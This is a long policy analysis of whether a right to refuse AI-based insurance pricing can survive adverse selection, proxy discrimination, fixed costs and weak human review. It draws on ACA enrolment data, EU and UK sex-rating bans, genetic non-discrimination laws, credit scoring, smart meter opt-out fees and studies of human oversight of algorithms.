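The Affordable Care Act, the national health insurance law of 2010, had a single pool, limits on price differences, and almost every available support. *Examining selection in Affordable Care Act (ACA) Marketplaces* lists tax credits for buyers, penalties for people without insurance, payments to insurers with sicker members, and a short annual enrollment period. People who missed that period could enroll later only after an event such as losing a job or having a baby. These late enrollees had significantly higher average monthly spending than people who enrolled during the annual period.

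Enrolment in the ACA's marketplaces grew rapidly in the years after the penalty fell to zero in 2019, though healthy people should have left in large numbers if compulsion had been holding the market together. Congress temporarily increased the tax credits during those years. In 2026 enrolment fell for the first time in seven years, according to *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* (2026) by KFF, an American health policy research organisation.

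The tax credits slow a death spiral because, unlike a fixed payment, they rise with the price of insurance. Suppose a household must pay $1,500 towards a standard plan that costs $6,000, and the government pays the other $4,500. If healthy people leave and the price rises to $7,000, the government pays the extra $1,000. The household still pays $1,500, so the higher price gives it no new reason to leave.

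The larger credits expired at the end of 2025. If the same household must now pay $3,000, its cost doubles even though the insurer's price hasn't changed. In *Millions drop Obamacare health coverage after subsidies expire and costs rise*, Swenson (2026) reports that KFF's Cynthia Cox said millions of people's premium payments rose by double- or even triple-digit percentages.

Marketplace enrolment fell 13%, from 22.1 million in 2025 to 19.2 million in February 2026. Sign-ups in January had been down by only about 800,000, but the February figure excludes people who signed up and then didn't pay their first bills. Individual-market enrolment, which includes policies sold outside the marketplaces, fell 18%, from 25.2 million people in June 2025 to 20.5 million in June 2026, according to KFF's *Individual Market Enrollment Continues to Fall Through Mid-2026* (2026).

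The federal government attributes the marketplace decline to its crackdown on fraudulent and "phantom" enrolments. KFF and other analysts mostly blame the higher payments. Differences between states offer some support for the analysts. Enrolment fell by 6% in state-run marketplaces, some of which partly replaced the lost credits, and by 15% in the federal one. But the same pattern would fit the government's explanation if the federal marketplace also had more fraudulent enrolments to remove.

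Many people who stayed seem to have bought less coverage, as New York's small firms did in the 1990s. The average deductible, the amount a patient pays before most coverage begins, rose by about $1,000 per person, according to KFF's *What We Know So Far About 2026 ACA Marketplace Enrollment* (2026).

People left because the government stopped paying part of their premiums, which would reduce enrolment even if everyone were equally healthy. This is not yet a death spiral, which would require the people who remain to have higher average claims and insurers to raise prices so far that more healthy people leave. The remaining tax credits still protect many buyers from those price increases.

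### Which supports a right to refuse would have

| Case | Did people have to buy? | Who helped pay? | What could people leave for? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1993 | No | Employers, for small-firm staff | HMOs | Little measurable loss of coverage; a shift to HMOs |
| New Jersey, 1993 | No | The state, for few people and briefly | Employer plans | Enrolment more than halved, then stabilised |
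| Harvard, 1995 | No, but nearly all did | Harvard, equally for every plan | HMOs | The generous plan closed |
| Massachusetts state employees, 1990s | No | The state, at 85% to 90% of any plan | HMOs | The generous plan survived |
| Massachusetts, from 2006 | Yes | The state, for people on lower incomes | Paying a penalty | More people insured; lower premiums |
| ACA, 2019 to 2025 | No penalty | The federal government, increasingly | Going uninsured | Enrolment grew |
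| ACA, 2026 | No penalty | The federal government, less than before | Going uninsured | Enrolment fell by 13% |

The ACA's marketplaces grew without a penalty for going uninsured, so compulsion was not essential. But where a pool held up well, healthy people had a strong reason to stay in it, and usually someone else paid a large part of their premiums.

Most drivers must have liability insurance, so few would drop their basic cover. But that requirement wouldn't keep careful drivers with a human underwriter unless a price rule also removed most of what they would save through AI pricing.

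No government or employer helps drivers pay for human pricing. A lawmaker could copy the Massachusetts employee plan and require insurers to cover 80% of the difference. This would reduce the driver's surcharge, excluding the $25 for suspicion, from $75 to $15. Other customers would pay the other $60, and insurers would have less reason to keep the cost of human pricing down.

Payments between insurers are a more precise tool. In Cutler and Zeckhauser's example, paying the generous plan an extra $30 for each sick member would reduce the price gap from $60 to $30. Sick people would then choose that plan, because its extras are worth $40 to them. Car insurance generally has no such system, but a similar payment would cover the driver's $25 for higher average claims and leave her to pay the $50 for the underwriter.

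These payments may not stabilize every market. They played only a minor role in the stability of the Massachusetts market after 2006, according to the Society of Actuaries (2016). But competition may suffer without well-designed payments. *Adverse Selection and (un)Natural Monopoly in Insurance Markets* (Kong, Layton and Shepard, 2023) shows that insurers can cut prices so far to attract healthy customers that few insurers survive, even when a mandate or subsidy keeps people insured. Customers who want a human underwriter might then find no insurer that offers one.

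Drivers could also exploit the freedom to switch. Suppose a driver's AI price is $150 in years when her tracking data look good and $400 in years when they look bad, while human pricing, which ignores those data, always costs $250. If she picks the lower price each year and half her years are bad, she pays $200 on average, although the AI prices average $275. The ACA addressed a similar problem by limiting when people may join. A comparable rule might make a driver's choice last three years, but that would be an odd restriction on a right to refuse.

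A right to refuse AI pricing would therefore start with compulsory basic cover and little else from this list. So Harvard is a better guide than New York to what would happen if people who refuse had to pay their pool's full cost.

Researchers could settle much of the disagreement by comparing a state that limits the surcharge for refusing AI pricing with a similar neighbouring state that lets insurers set it freely. For several years, they would need to track the share of drivers who refuse, the average claims of those drivers, and how much optional cover all drivers buy. If claims among people who refuse kept rising while careful drivers cut their cover, the critics would be right about the market as a whole. If careful drivers merely switched to AI pricing and stayed fully insured, the market would be safe, but the right to refuse would still be at risk.

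## What happened when insurers were barred from using sex, genes or credit scores

A law could protect people who refuse AI pricing by barring insurers from using that refusal to set prices. Insurers could still charge customers different prices based on other factors. Lawmakers have already tried this kind of rule, called a classification ban, for sex, genetic tests and credit scores.

Supporters expect that banning insurers from pricing on a customer's refusal of AI decisions would remove the penalty for refusing, at little cost to anyone else. Sceptics doubt that the law can take one fact out of pricing. They expect insurers to infer it from facts they may still use, or customers to take advantage of knowing something about themselves that the insurer can't use.

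### How a deleted fact comes back

EU countries used to let insurers charge men and women different prices if statistics showed that sex affected risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged this exception, and in 2011 the Court of Justice struck it down (C-236/09). The court feared the exception could last indefinitely (Gil-Bazo, 2016, *Did Europe increase the price of insurance for women?*). The ban took effect on 21 December 2012.

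Under the European Commission's guidelines, insurers may still use facts that correlate with sex, as long as those facts affect risk in their own right. *Test Achats*, a guide by the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives shoe size as an example of an unlawful proxy. It also warns that charging builders more, even if they do crash more often, could be indirect discrimination because most builders are men.

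When an insurer deletes sex from its pricing formula, other factors correlated with sex partly replace it, even if the insurer doesn't intend this. Suppose a market has 50 men and 50 women, and 40 of the men but only 10 of the women drive fast cars. A woman with a slow car has expected claims of $200. Being a man adds $100, and driving a fast car adds $50.

Once the insurer removes sex from its formula, it can compare only fast cars with slow ones. Drivers of fast cars cost the insurer $330 on average and drivers of slow cars cost it $220, so the surcharge for a fast car rises from $50 to $110. The surcharge rises by $60 only because most drivers of fast cars are men.

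The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a way to avoid this. The insurer first calculates prices with sex included, so that the formula gives the car its proper weight. It then charges everyone the average of the male and female prices for their type of car.

| Method | Average price for men | Average price for women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use sex | $340 | $210 | $130 |
| Delete sex | $308 | $242 | $66 |
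| Average sex out | $290 | $260 | $30 |

The last $30 reflects the cars themselves. Deleting sex therefore leaves in place $36 of the $100 that sex had added.

*How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?* (Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler, 2014) compared the two methods on about 36,000 German car liability policies from 2011. Men aged 21 to 25 paid €129 more than comparable women. The difference was small between ages 26 and 65, and women in their early seventies paid about €37 more than comparable men.

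For most ages, removing sex from the pricing model gave almost the same prices as averaging out its effect, so proxies for sex mattered little. They mattered more for young and old drivers. With sex removed, young women would still have paid less than under the averaging method, possibly because men aged 21 to 25 drove cars with engines about a third more powerful. These predictions are based on one insurer's prices before the ban and don't show what it charged afterwards.

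A proxy preserves more of the original gap when it is more closely correlated with the forbidden fact. In a simulation by Aseervatham and colleagues, a proxy with a correlation of 0.6 preserved about 30% of the gap. Sex and fast cars have the same correlation in the invented market above, but the strongest correlation in the German data was about 0.3.

City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) describes proxy discrimination by ethnicity in a set of motor policies. Under standard pricing models, young members of one minority group would pay more than they would if ethnicity had no direct or indirect effect on prices. The researchers propose a similar averaging method to remove the difference.

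Averaging a customer's sex or ethnicity out of the price requires someone to record it, which is awkward. Refusal is easier to handle because the insurer already has the driver's request for a human underwriter on file, and a law could let it use that record only to check its prices for proxies.

### British premiums after the ban on sex

According to HM Treasury's *The Use of Gender in Pricing Insurance Policies* (2019), the British government had forecast that premiums might rise by up to 25% for young women and fall by 10% for men. Two early surveys found different outcomes.

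GoCompare, a price comparison website, studied 7 million quotes from November 2012 to November 2013. Gil-Bazo reports that women's premiums fell by £59 overall and that the only increase was £9, for women aged 17 to 20. Premiums for men and women together fell by £146, so men's must have fallen further than women's. ITIJ's *Industry adapts to gender rule* reports that a survey by the AA, a British motoring organisation, found a bigger rise for young women, of about 12%, and almost no change for men aged 17 to 22.

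Women's premiums rose relative to men's in both surveys, as the forecast implied, but neither survey can separate the effect of the ban from other causes of premium changes that year. Even six years later, HM Treasury found too little data to measure the effect. Insurers and trade bodies told the Treasury that firms were very unlikely to still be using sex to set individual prices. The rules do let insurers use sex to decide which customers to market to.

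The AA's figures also suggested that insurers were giving more weight to occupation. Fitch, a credit rating agency, replied that occupation is a valid sign of how people drive, according to Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*. Fitch cited a 2011 survey in which harbour pilots, traditionally men, got cheaper quotes than nurses, mostly women. If occupation had been standing in for sex, the pilots should have paid more.

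But the survey can't show what insurers did after the ban, because in 2011 they could still ask a customer's sex and had no need for a substitute. Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, compared quotes from before and after the ban in *Indirect Gender Discrimination and the 'Test-Achats Ruling'* (2015). He found signs that insurers had begun to vary young drivers' prices according to how male-dominated their occupations were.

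Telematics also spread widely in Britain after the ban, according to a review by HM Treasury. A careful young woman who could no longer get a discount for her sex could get one by letting an insurer track her driving. The review does not establish that the ban caused the growth. If the ban did cause it, protecting one kind of information made another more valuable. A ban on penalising refusal could also make insurers keener to buy data that drivers never agreed to share.

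### Redesigned contracts and departing customers

An insurer that must charge everyone the same price can still change what it sells. Annuities, which turn savings into an income for life, are an example because women live longer than men on average. Suppose a man and a woman each pay £150,000. He expects to live another 15 years and she expects to live another 20, and the insurer earns no interest or profit. With separate prices, he gets £10,000 a year and she gets £7,500. With one price, they both get about £8,570, which moves roughly £21,400 from him to her over their lifetimes.

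The insurer could then add an annuity that pays more in the early years and less later. Men would tend to choose it because they are less likely to live to the years when it pays less, and this would undo part of the redistribution from men to women. Finkelstein, Poterba and Rothschild (2009), in *Redistribution by insurance market regulation*, modelled Britain's then-compulsory annuity market and found that redesigned contracts could undo up to half of that redistribution.

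A car insurer could treat people who refuse AI pricing in much the same way. If it offered human-priced policies only with a $2,000 deductible, it would deter the drivers who expect to claim most often. Its prices might comply with the ban, but a careful driver who wanted a human to set the price would have to accept worse cover.

Customers may also leave. In 2020 Chile banned sex-based prices in private health insurance, where customers can switch to a public insurer. Figueroa (2023), in *Guaranteed Renewable Contracts*, estimates that implementing the ban would raise private prices by more than 30%, as men with low costs moved to the public system and women with high costs moved to private insurers. Community rating without a requirement to buy insurance had the same weakness. Most drivers have no public insurer to join, so a ban on pricing based on their refusal of AI decisions is less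 likely to make them leave the market.

### Laws that protect people who refuse a genetic test

Some laws on genetic testing already protect the right to refuse. Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 makes it a crime to require a genetic test as a condition of a contract or service, or to turn someone away for refusing to take a test or disclose the results. Offenders face fines of up to C$1 million, up to five years in prison, or both. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the act in 2020.

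Australia's ban has applied to life insurers since 8 October 2026. They may not use genetic test results, or the fact that a person or their relative has had a test or been advised to have one, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Australia bans life insurance providers from using genetic data to restrict coverage* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026) reports that the ban created a strict liability offence, so a prosecutor need not prove that the insurer meant to break the law. Customers can take disputes to the country's financial complaints authority, and the law requires a review every five years, according to LSJ's *Genetic testing results now protected from life insurers* (2026).

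A rule on AI pricing modelled on Australia's would stop insurers from using a driving score or a driver's lack of one.

The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 covers less. It applies to health insurers and employers but not to life, disability or long-term care insurers, although some states restrict those too. Britain relies on a voluntary code agreed between the government and insurers. Insurers may ask for a predictive test result only for Huntington disease, and only if the customer wants more than £500,000 of life cover. Customers may volunteer good results, for instance to show they did not inherit a parent's condition.

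Letting people volunteer good genetic test results can start the unraveling again. Someone whose parent has Huntington disease has a 50% chance of carrying the mutation that causes it. Suppose 100 such people apply for life insurance, ten have taken the test, and the five with good results show them to the insurer. Of the 95 who stay silent, 50 (53%) are carriers. If half of the original 100 had taken the test, 67% of the silent applicants would be carriers. If all 100 had taken it, every silent applicant would be a carrier.

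*Genetic Adverse Selection* (Oster, Shoulson and colleagues, 2009) reports that only 5% to 10% of people at risk of Huntington's disease take the genetic test. The disease has no cure, and many people fear a bad result. Because so few are tested, an insurer learns little when an applicant reports no result. Drivers have much less reason to fear a driving score, so a law that let them volunteer good scores would probably give less protection to those who didn't share one.

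### What Huntington carriers did with their knowledge

Huntington disease gradually damages movement, thinking and mood, usually starting between the ages of 30 and 50. Patients need some form of care for at least ten years on average. Oster and colleagues studied 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk because of their family history and had not taken the genetic test when they joined the study.

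When healthy people applied for long-term care cover, the insurers whose application forms were reviewed did not ask about genetic risk. The market therefore worked much as it would under a ban on using genetic information.

About 10% of people in a comparison group from the general population had long-term care insurance. The share was 25% among people at risk and close to 50% among those who knew from the test that they were carriers.

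People who take the test may be more cautious than others and buy more insurance anyway. Comparing carriers with people who tested negative avoids this problem, because both groups chose to be tested and differed only by chance. Carriers were 30 percentage points more likely to have cover. But only 91 people took the test during the study, and Oster and colleagues had to infer the results, which they could do for 67.

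People who carried the gene had a good reason to buy insurance. An ordinary customer could expect about 82 cents back for each dollar of premium, while a carrier aged 40 could expect almost $4.

Even so, carriers are too rare to do the market much harm. If one person in 10,000 is a carrier, and carriers have a 50% chance of buying cover while everyone else has a 10% chance, the carrier raises average claims by only about 0.2%. If 3% were carriers, claims would reach $1.24 for every dollar of premium, and the insurer would have to raise its price or stop selling. In Oster and colleagues' own model, which assumes a single insurer, the breaking point is also about 3%. They estimated that only 0.1% of people would learn of a comparable risk even if everyone eligible took a relevant test.

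Far more than 3% of drivers would benefit from hiding a driving score, but each would gain much less than a Huntington carrier, who could expect nearly five times as much back per dollar as an ordinary customer. In Jin and Vasserman's study, even the worst-scoring fifth of drivers had only 40% more claims than unmonitored drivers.

### Forecasts of higher premiums, and what has happened since

In 2014 Robert Howard forecast for the Canadian Institute of Actuaries that a ban on insurers using genetic information would raise term life premiums by about 30% for men and 50% for women. His 2016 study of critical illness insurance, which pays a lump sum when a customer develops a listed disease, also predicted high levels of adverse selection. *Genetic prediction and adverse selection* (Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér, 2024) contrasts the 2016 study with earlier actuarial studies, which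 often found that genetic tests were unlikely to cause much adverse selection.

So far the gloomier forecasts look too high. Azevedo and colleagues, in a 2026 revision of their paper, note that critical illness markets are growing and do not appear to suffer much from adverse selection. In a recent survey of American insurers that sell this cover, every company reported claims at or below what it expected. But most people have not taken a genetic test, so the conditions that worried the actuaries have not arisen.

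Azevedo and colleagues used the records of more than 400,000 people in the UK Biobank, a health database, to estimate what would happen if everyone knew their genetic risks. They focused on polygenic indexes rather than rare mutations. These indexes add up the tiny effects of a million or more genetic variants to predict common diseases such as heart disease and breast cancer.

They measured how much more than her own fair price a customer would have to pay if she shared a pool only with people at least as risky as herself. If r is her risk and A is the average risk in that pool, then

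Extra price = [A ÷ (1 − A)] ÷ [r ÷ (1 − r)] − 1

A customer with a 20% risk in a pool that averages 25% faces an extra price of 33%. Azevedo and colleagues report the lowest extra price among the 80% of customers with the least risk. In earlier research by Nathaniel Hendren, this figure was 7% to 35% where insurers sold cover and 43% to 83% where they had stopped selling it. The table gives results for a policy covering six diseases when insurers may use ordinary medical facts but not genes.

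| What customers know | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary medical facts only | 9% | 9% |
| Today's genetic predictions as well | 31% | 27% |
| Future predictions, low estimate | 54% | 46% |
| Future predictions, high estimate | 244% | 146% |

The policy would still fall within the range of markets that work with today's genetic predictions, but it could collapse with future ones. Azevedo and colleagues find high levels of selection even if only half of customers know their future predictions. The high estimate assumes that predictions capture everything that twin studies attribute to genes, which may never happen.

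Driving scores are more like polygenic indexes than like the Huntington test, because nearly every driver could have one. A ban on penalising refusal might therefore look harmless while few drivers know their scores, then become expensive once drivers can see them on their phones or in their cars.

### Credit scores and race

Many American car insurers charge more to people with poor credit histories. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts do not allow this. Michigan banned credit scores in a 2019 reform, but consumer advocates complained that insurers could still use other credit information.

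In Washington state, Mike Kreidler, then the insurance commissioner, tried to ban credit scoring without a new law. He issued an emergency rule in March 2021, arguing that pandemic relief measures had made credit reports unreliable. A court threw it out that October. Kreidler issued a longer-lasting rule in early 2022, but a judge struck it down in August because the legislature had expressly allowed insurers to use credit history. Drivers with good credit stood to lose their discounts, which gave insurers a popular argument against the ban, much as Peppet would have predicted.

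In a 2007 study of car insurance, the Federal Trade Commission made one of the most detailed estimates of who gains and who loses when insurers use credit scores. Adding the scores to a pricing model lowered predicted claims for 59% of customers and raised them for 41%. A ban would reverse this, so more people would pay more than would pay less. The scores raised average predicted claims by 10% for African Americans and 4.2% for Hispanics, and lowered them for white and Asian customers.

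Insurers may not use race, so the commission checked whether credit scores were acting as a proxy for it. When it added race, ethnicity and income to the model, much as in the first step of Pope and Sydnor's method, credit scores still raised predicted claims for African Americans by 8.9%, so the proxy effect accounted for only about one percentage point of the 10% increase. Averaging race out of the formula would save black drivers little, and much less than banning credit scores would. The commission's figures are old, though, and they came from data that insurers supplied voluntarily, which one commissioner criticised in a dissent.

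Lawmakers would face the same choice over refusal. If people who block tracking in their browsers had more crashes for reasons unrelated to refusing, they would still pay higher premiums after the proxy effect was removed, unless insurers were banned from using browser information to set prices.

### Guessing what a blank file would have shown

When decision-makers lose access to a fact about someone, they may try to guess it. "Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on job application forms. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr tested the effect of these laws in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018). They sent about 15,000 applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the laws took effect. The applicants' names suggested they were black or white, and some had a felony conviction.

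Laws that removed questions about criminal records from job applications addressed a real problem, because employers who asked about records were 63% more likely to call back applicants without one. But removing the question widened the racial gap in callbacks. At companies that had asked it, white applicants went from receiving 107 callbacks for every 100 that similar black applicants received to receiving 143. Black applicants without records lost callbacks, while white applicants with records gained them. Employers seem to have assumed that black applicants had records and white applicants did not.

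An insurer can make the same kind of guess about a driver with no driving score. Suppose careful drivers cost the insurer $200 a year and risky drivers cost it $400. In the north of a city 80% of drivers are careful, and in the south 60% are. A careful driver who accepts tracking pays $200 in either place. If she refuses, and the law lets the insurer set her price using her address but not her refusal, she pays the local average, which is $240 in the north and $280 in the south.

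The insurer has obeyed the ban, but a customer who refuses pays $40 more if she lives in the north and $80 more if she lives in the south. The insurer has used other people's data to estimate what hers would show. If the south is poorer or has more black residents, the right will cost those groups more to use. Asking for a human underwriter doesn't necessarily help, since a person can also guess from an address.

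Many American states already have a rule for customers with blank credit files, based on a model law by the National Council of Insurance Legislators, an association of state lawmakers. The insurer must treat such a customer's credit as neutral or leave credit out of the price, unless it shows the regulator that the missing history is related to risk. If the same rule applied to customers who refuse AI decisions, it would probably remove the $25 that the driver's insurer charged out of suspicion. It would allow the $25 for higher average claims only if the insurer had data to support it.

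But hardly anyone avoids borrowing for years just to get a neutral credit score, whereas a driver can refuse tracking in a minute. A guaranteed neutral price for refusing would therefore attract drivers with bad scores, as strict price equality did.

A ban on charging drivers more for refusing to be tracked would also have to cover missing data, because a missing driving score is an almost perfect proxy for refusal. Otherwise, an insurer could ignore the refusal itself and charge extra for "score unavailable". A driver who only wants a human underwriter is easier to protect, since nothing in her file is blank.

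A regulator could test whether such a ban works by making insurers record refusals in a file that their pricing software cannot read. If using a privacy browser added $5 to a premium before the ban and $30 after it, while its users' claims stayed the same, the insurer would be recovering the penalty through a proxy. If the surcharge stayed at $5 but the average claims of people who refuse rose every year, the greater danger would be that risky drivers were refusing in order to hide their scores.

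## Whether a human alternative stays open and makes a difference

Even if a ban on penalising refusal works perfectly and the driver pays nothing extra to avoid the AI model, she still needs an underwriter to read her file. Pessimists expect human review to decline as customers stop using it, until anyone who refuses the model gets a long wait or a person who repeats its answer. Optimists think the law can make firms keep competent staff. The two sides also disagree about how many decisions those staff would change.

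### Why a human service costs more per person as people leave

Part of the cost of a human service is fixed, however few people use it. An insurer that prices nearly everything with AI would still need a few underwriters, someone to train them, and a way to set prices without the model. Suppose this costs $1 million a year.

| People who use the service | Cost per user |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | $10 |
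| 10,000 | $100 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 |

Each customer who leaves raises the cost for those who stay, even if all of them drive equally well. This increase depends only on how many customers leave, whereas unraveling depended on which ones left. A ban on treating refusal as a sign of risk therefore does not prevent it.

If users have to cover the cost themselves, a small drop in demand can close the service. Suppose 100,000 customers would like a human underwriter, and the most that each would pay is spread evenly from $0 to $50. A fee of $13.82 covers the $1,000,000 cost, because about 72,400 customers pay it. If only 80,000 customers would like an underwriter, the fee has to be $25, and half of them pay. At 79,000, no fee is enough, because the fee that raises the most money is still $25, and it brings in $987,500.

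An insurer with two million customers could avoid this by charging each of them 50 cents. Small insurers could share a department. If ten firms with 1,000 users each ran a joint service for the same $1,000,000, it would cost $100 per user instead of $1,000.

### What people pay to refuse a smart meter

For more than a decade, American electricity companies have charged customers who refuse smart meters. A smart meter sends its readings by radio, so a household that refuses one usually needs an employee to come and read its older meter. These fees have little to do with risk, so they show what happens to a charge like the $50 for the driver's underwriter when suspicion and higher claims play no part.

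In 2012, California's utility regulator, the CPUC, set the fees for opting out of a smart meter at an initial $75 and then $10 a month, or $10 and then $5 a month for poorer households. The charges help maintain two meter-reading systems, according to the *SmartMeter™ opt-out program* page of PG&E, one of the state's large utilities.

PG&E estimated that it needed $16.0 million for 2012 and 2013. It expected the fees to bring in about $7.7 million and asked to collect the rest from all its customers. In *Decision Regarding SmartMeter Opt-Out Provisions*, administrative law judge Yip-Kikugawa (2014) proposed that people who refuse should generally bear the cost, but kept the fees at their 2012 level to limit the effect on bills. CPUC's *Digest of Differences* compares her draft with a rival one that stopped the charges after three years. That limit now applies, so a PG&E customer who refuses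 pays $435 in total, and a poorer customer pays $190.

Some Californian towns and counties wanted to refuse smart meters on behalf of all their residents, but Yip-Kikugawa's proposal ruled this out. A whole town would probably have been cheaper to serve than the same number of scattered households, because one employee could read every meter on a street.

Far fewer people refused smart meters than PG&E had expected. It first forecast 148,500 and later cut the forecast to about 54,000. In a filing, PG&E (2012) reported about 31,400 requests, equal to 0.6% of the 5.2 million electric smart meters it had installed.

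### How the fee depends on the number who refuse

Maryland has unusually clear figures on fixed costs. Baltimore Gas and Electric (BGE) estimated that it would need a monthly fee of $14.39 if 1% of customers refused, but only $4.26 if 4% did, according to Maryland Public Service Commission's *Order No. 87264* (2015). A simple formula fits both estimates:

Monthly fee = $0.88 + $13.51 ÷ (percentage who refuse)

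At a 1% refusal rate, fixed costs account for 94% of the fee. At 0.5%, the formula gives a fee of about $28. This estimate is rough because the formula is based on two data points and scattered households can take longer to visit.

The commission had assumed that 1% of customers would refuse a smart meter, and set the fee at $75 up front and $11 a month. By November 2015 about 4.1% had none, so the commission cut the monthly fee to $5.50. But more than half of those customers had never decided to refuse. BGE had enrolled them because it couldn't reach their meters and they hadn't answered its fifteen attempts to contact them. The inaccessible meters were mostly in poorer parts of Baltimore and the surrounding county.

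These households were paying the fee without having chosen to refuse, and their payments lowered it for those who had. Under the formula, the fee would be $4.18 if all 4.1% shared the fixed costs, but $8.39 if only the 1.8% who had actually refused did. BGE expected the total to fall to 1% by 2018, which would raise the cost per household again.

Some fees are much higher. Central Maine Power charges $40 and then, since July 2025, $19.63 a month, or about $236 a year, according to its *Smart Meters* page. The company reads the meter only every other month and estimates the bill in between. Versant Power, another Maine utility, charges $11.45 a month, or half that for poorer households, according to its *Advanced metering opt out* page. Maine's regulator and highest court have settled that such fees are lawful, according to the State of Maine's *Smart Meter Info* (2024). In New Mexico, the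 utility PNM warns customers that its fee may change with the number who refuse.

Vermont's legislature instead banned the fees. Morgan (2026), testifying for the utility Green Mountain Power, told legislators that 8,000 of its 275,000 customers had refused and that about 60 more ask to each year. The company supported a bill that would let utilities apply to charge customers who refuse, because other customers currently pay for the visits.

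| Utility | Fee at the time | Share without a smart meter by request |
|---|---|---|
| PG&E, California, 2012 | $75, then $10 a month | About 0.6% |
| BGE, Maryland, 2015 | $75, then $11 a month | About 1.8% |
| Green Mountain Power, Vermont, 2026 | None | Just under 3% |

Fees may explain some of the difference, but the years and local politics also differ, and PG&E had only just started its programme. Vermont's figure is the most useful for insurance. Refusing was free there, yet 97% of customers took the smart meter, which suggests that a free right to refuse need not be expensive if refusing brings no financial gain. Drivers whose tracking data counts against them stand to gain financially by refusing AI pricing, so more people might refuse it.

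The old equipment can also disappear. In 2019 Iowa's regulator let customers of one utility keep their analogue meters at no extra charge, but only until the meters needed replacing, according to NCSL's *Smart Meter Opt-Out Policies*. After that, a customer could still avoid the radio signal by asking for a digital meter that doesn't transmit, but she could no longer refuse a digital meter.

### A duty to accept cash

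A 2020 New York City law requires most shops and restaurants to accept cash and forbids them to charge cash customers more. The law exempts online and telephone orders, as well as shops with a machine that converts cash into a prepaid card without a fee. Shops may also refuse notes larger than $20.

The shop pays for its till, change and trips to the bank, and can recover the cost from all its customers through its prices. A customer who uses cash once a year has the same right as one who uses it daily. Nobody needs to estimate how many people will refuse cards, whereas Maryland's commission had to estimate refusals for meters.

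But a shop can't handle cash for long if every bank nearby stops accepting it. Since September 2024, Britain has required its largest banks to assess whether communities can withdraw and deposit cash, and to fill significant gaps. British shops may still refuse cash, so people who can withdraw it nearby may have nowhere to spend it.

A duty to offer human underwriters would have the same weakness as New York's law. Insurers could comply only if they could hire people who still knew how to price a policy without the model.

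Skills may fade even among people who keep their jobs. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth of the type studied in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. Still, these doctors were examining patients regularly, and an underwriter who prices one file a month by hand would get much less practice.

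### Whether human reviewers improve decisions

A law can keep a person in the process without making the decisions better. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on human oversight of government software and concluded that people are generally unable to do the checking these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make flawed software look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift blame to whoever signed off.

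Green wanted agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it. The human review example in the section on surcharges assumed that reviewers corrected four errors in five. By Green's standard, a firm would have to prove this with evidence from its own staff.

Later findings are more mixed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, especially on decision tasks. But where people alone did better than the AI, the combination tended to do better still. A reviewer is therefore most useful on cases where she outperforms the software, and a firm that sends her cases at random wastes much of her time.

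*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a software risk assessment in some bail cases and not in others. The assessment did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, and the software alone would have made worse decisions. This is a counterexample to the view that machines usually decide better, although a judge at a bail hearing has far more information than an underwriter gets from a driving record.

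A person's ability to catch a wrong score seems to depend a great deal on what else they can see. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-abuse hotline used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A fault made the software show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. They had the details of the call and could look up the family's records. An underwriter who sees only "high risk" on a screen has no comparable way to notice a mistake.

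### How review becomes a formality

The best-known example of human review in name only comes from health insurance. KFF Health News cites investigations by ProPublica and other outlets into software that quickly denies claims, apparently with little human review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account.

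Reviewing all the denials at that speed would take 100 hours. At five minutes each, the reviews would take 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months. An insurer saves a lot by making review a formality, so a rule that only requires a doctor's signature is weak. A regulator could set a minimum time for difficult cases, or a maximum number of files per reviewer per day.

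Reviewers also need the authority to disagree with the model. If an employee can approve the model's answer with one click but needs a manager's permission to reject it, she will approve most answers when she is busy. A bonus for closing files quickly has the same effect. An inspector can spot both the permission rule and the bonus fairly easily.

The reviewer should also see the evidence before the model's answer. If she writes down her own price for a policy and then learns that the model's is $90 higher, she has to explain the difference. If she sees the model's price first, she may just look for reasons to accept it. Reviewing this way takes more time, so a firm might do it for only a sample of cases.

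Records of how often each reviewer overturns the model's decisions would reveal those who never do. But a high rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careful. Suppose the model denies 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. A careless reviewer who overturns 100 denials at random corrects about ten errors and reverses about 90 correct denials. A careful one who overturns 60 might correct 50 errors and reverse only ten correct denials. The careless reviewer has the higher overturn rate, so a regulator also needs to check a sample of the decisions.

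### How many people appeal, and how many win

Even a good human reviewer can't help people who don't appeal. American insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021, and customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of the denials. Josh Becker, a California state senator, cites these KFF figures in InsuranceNewsNet's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance*. KFF's own *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021* (2023), which covers plans sold through the federal marketplace, found that insurers upheld 59% of appealed denials.

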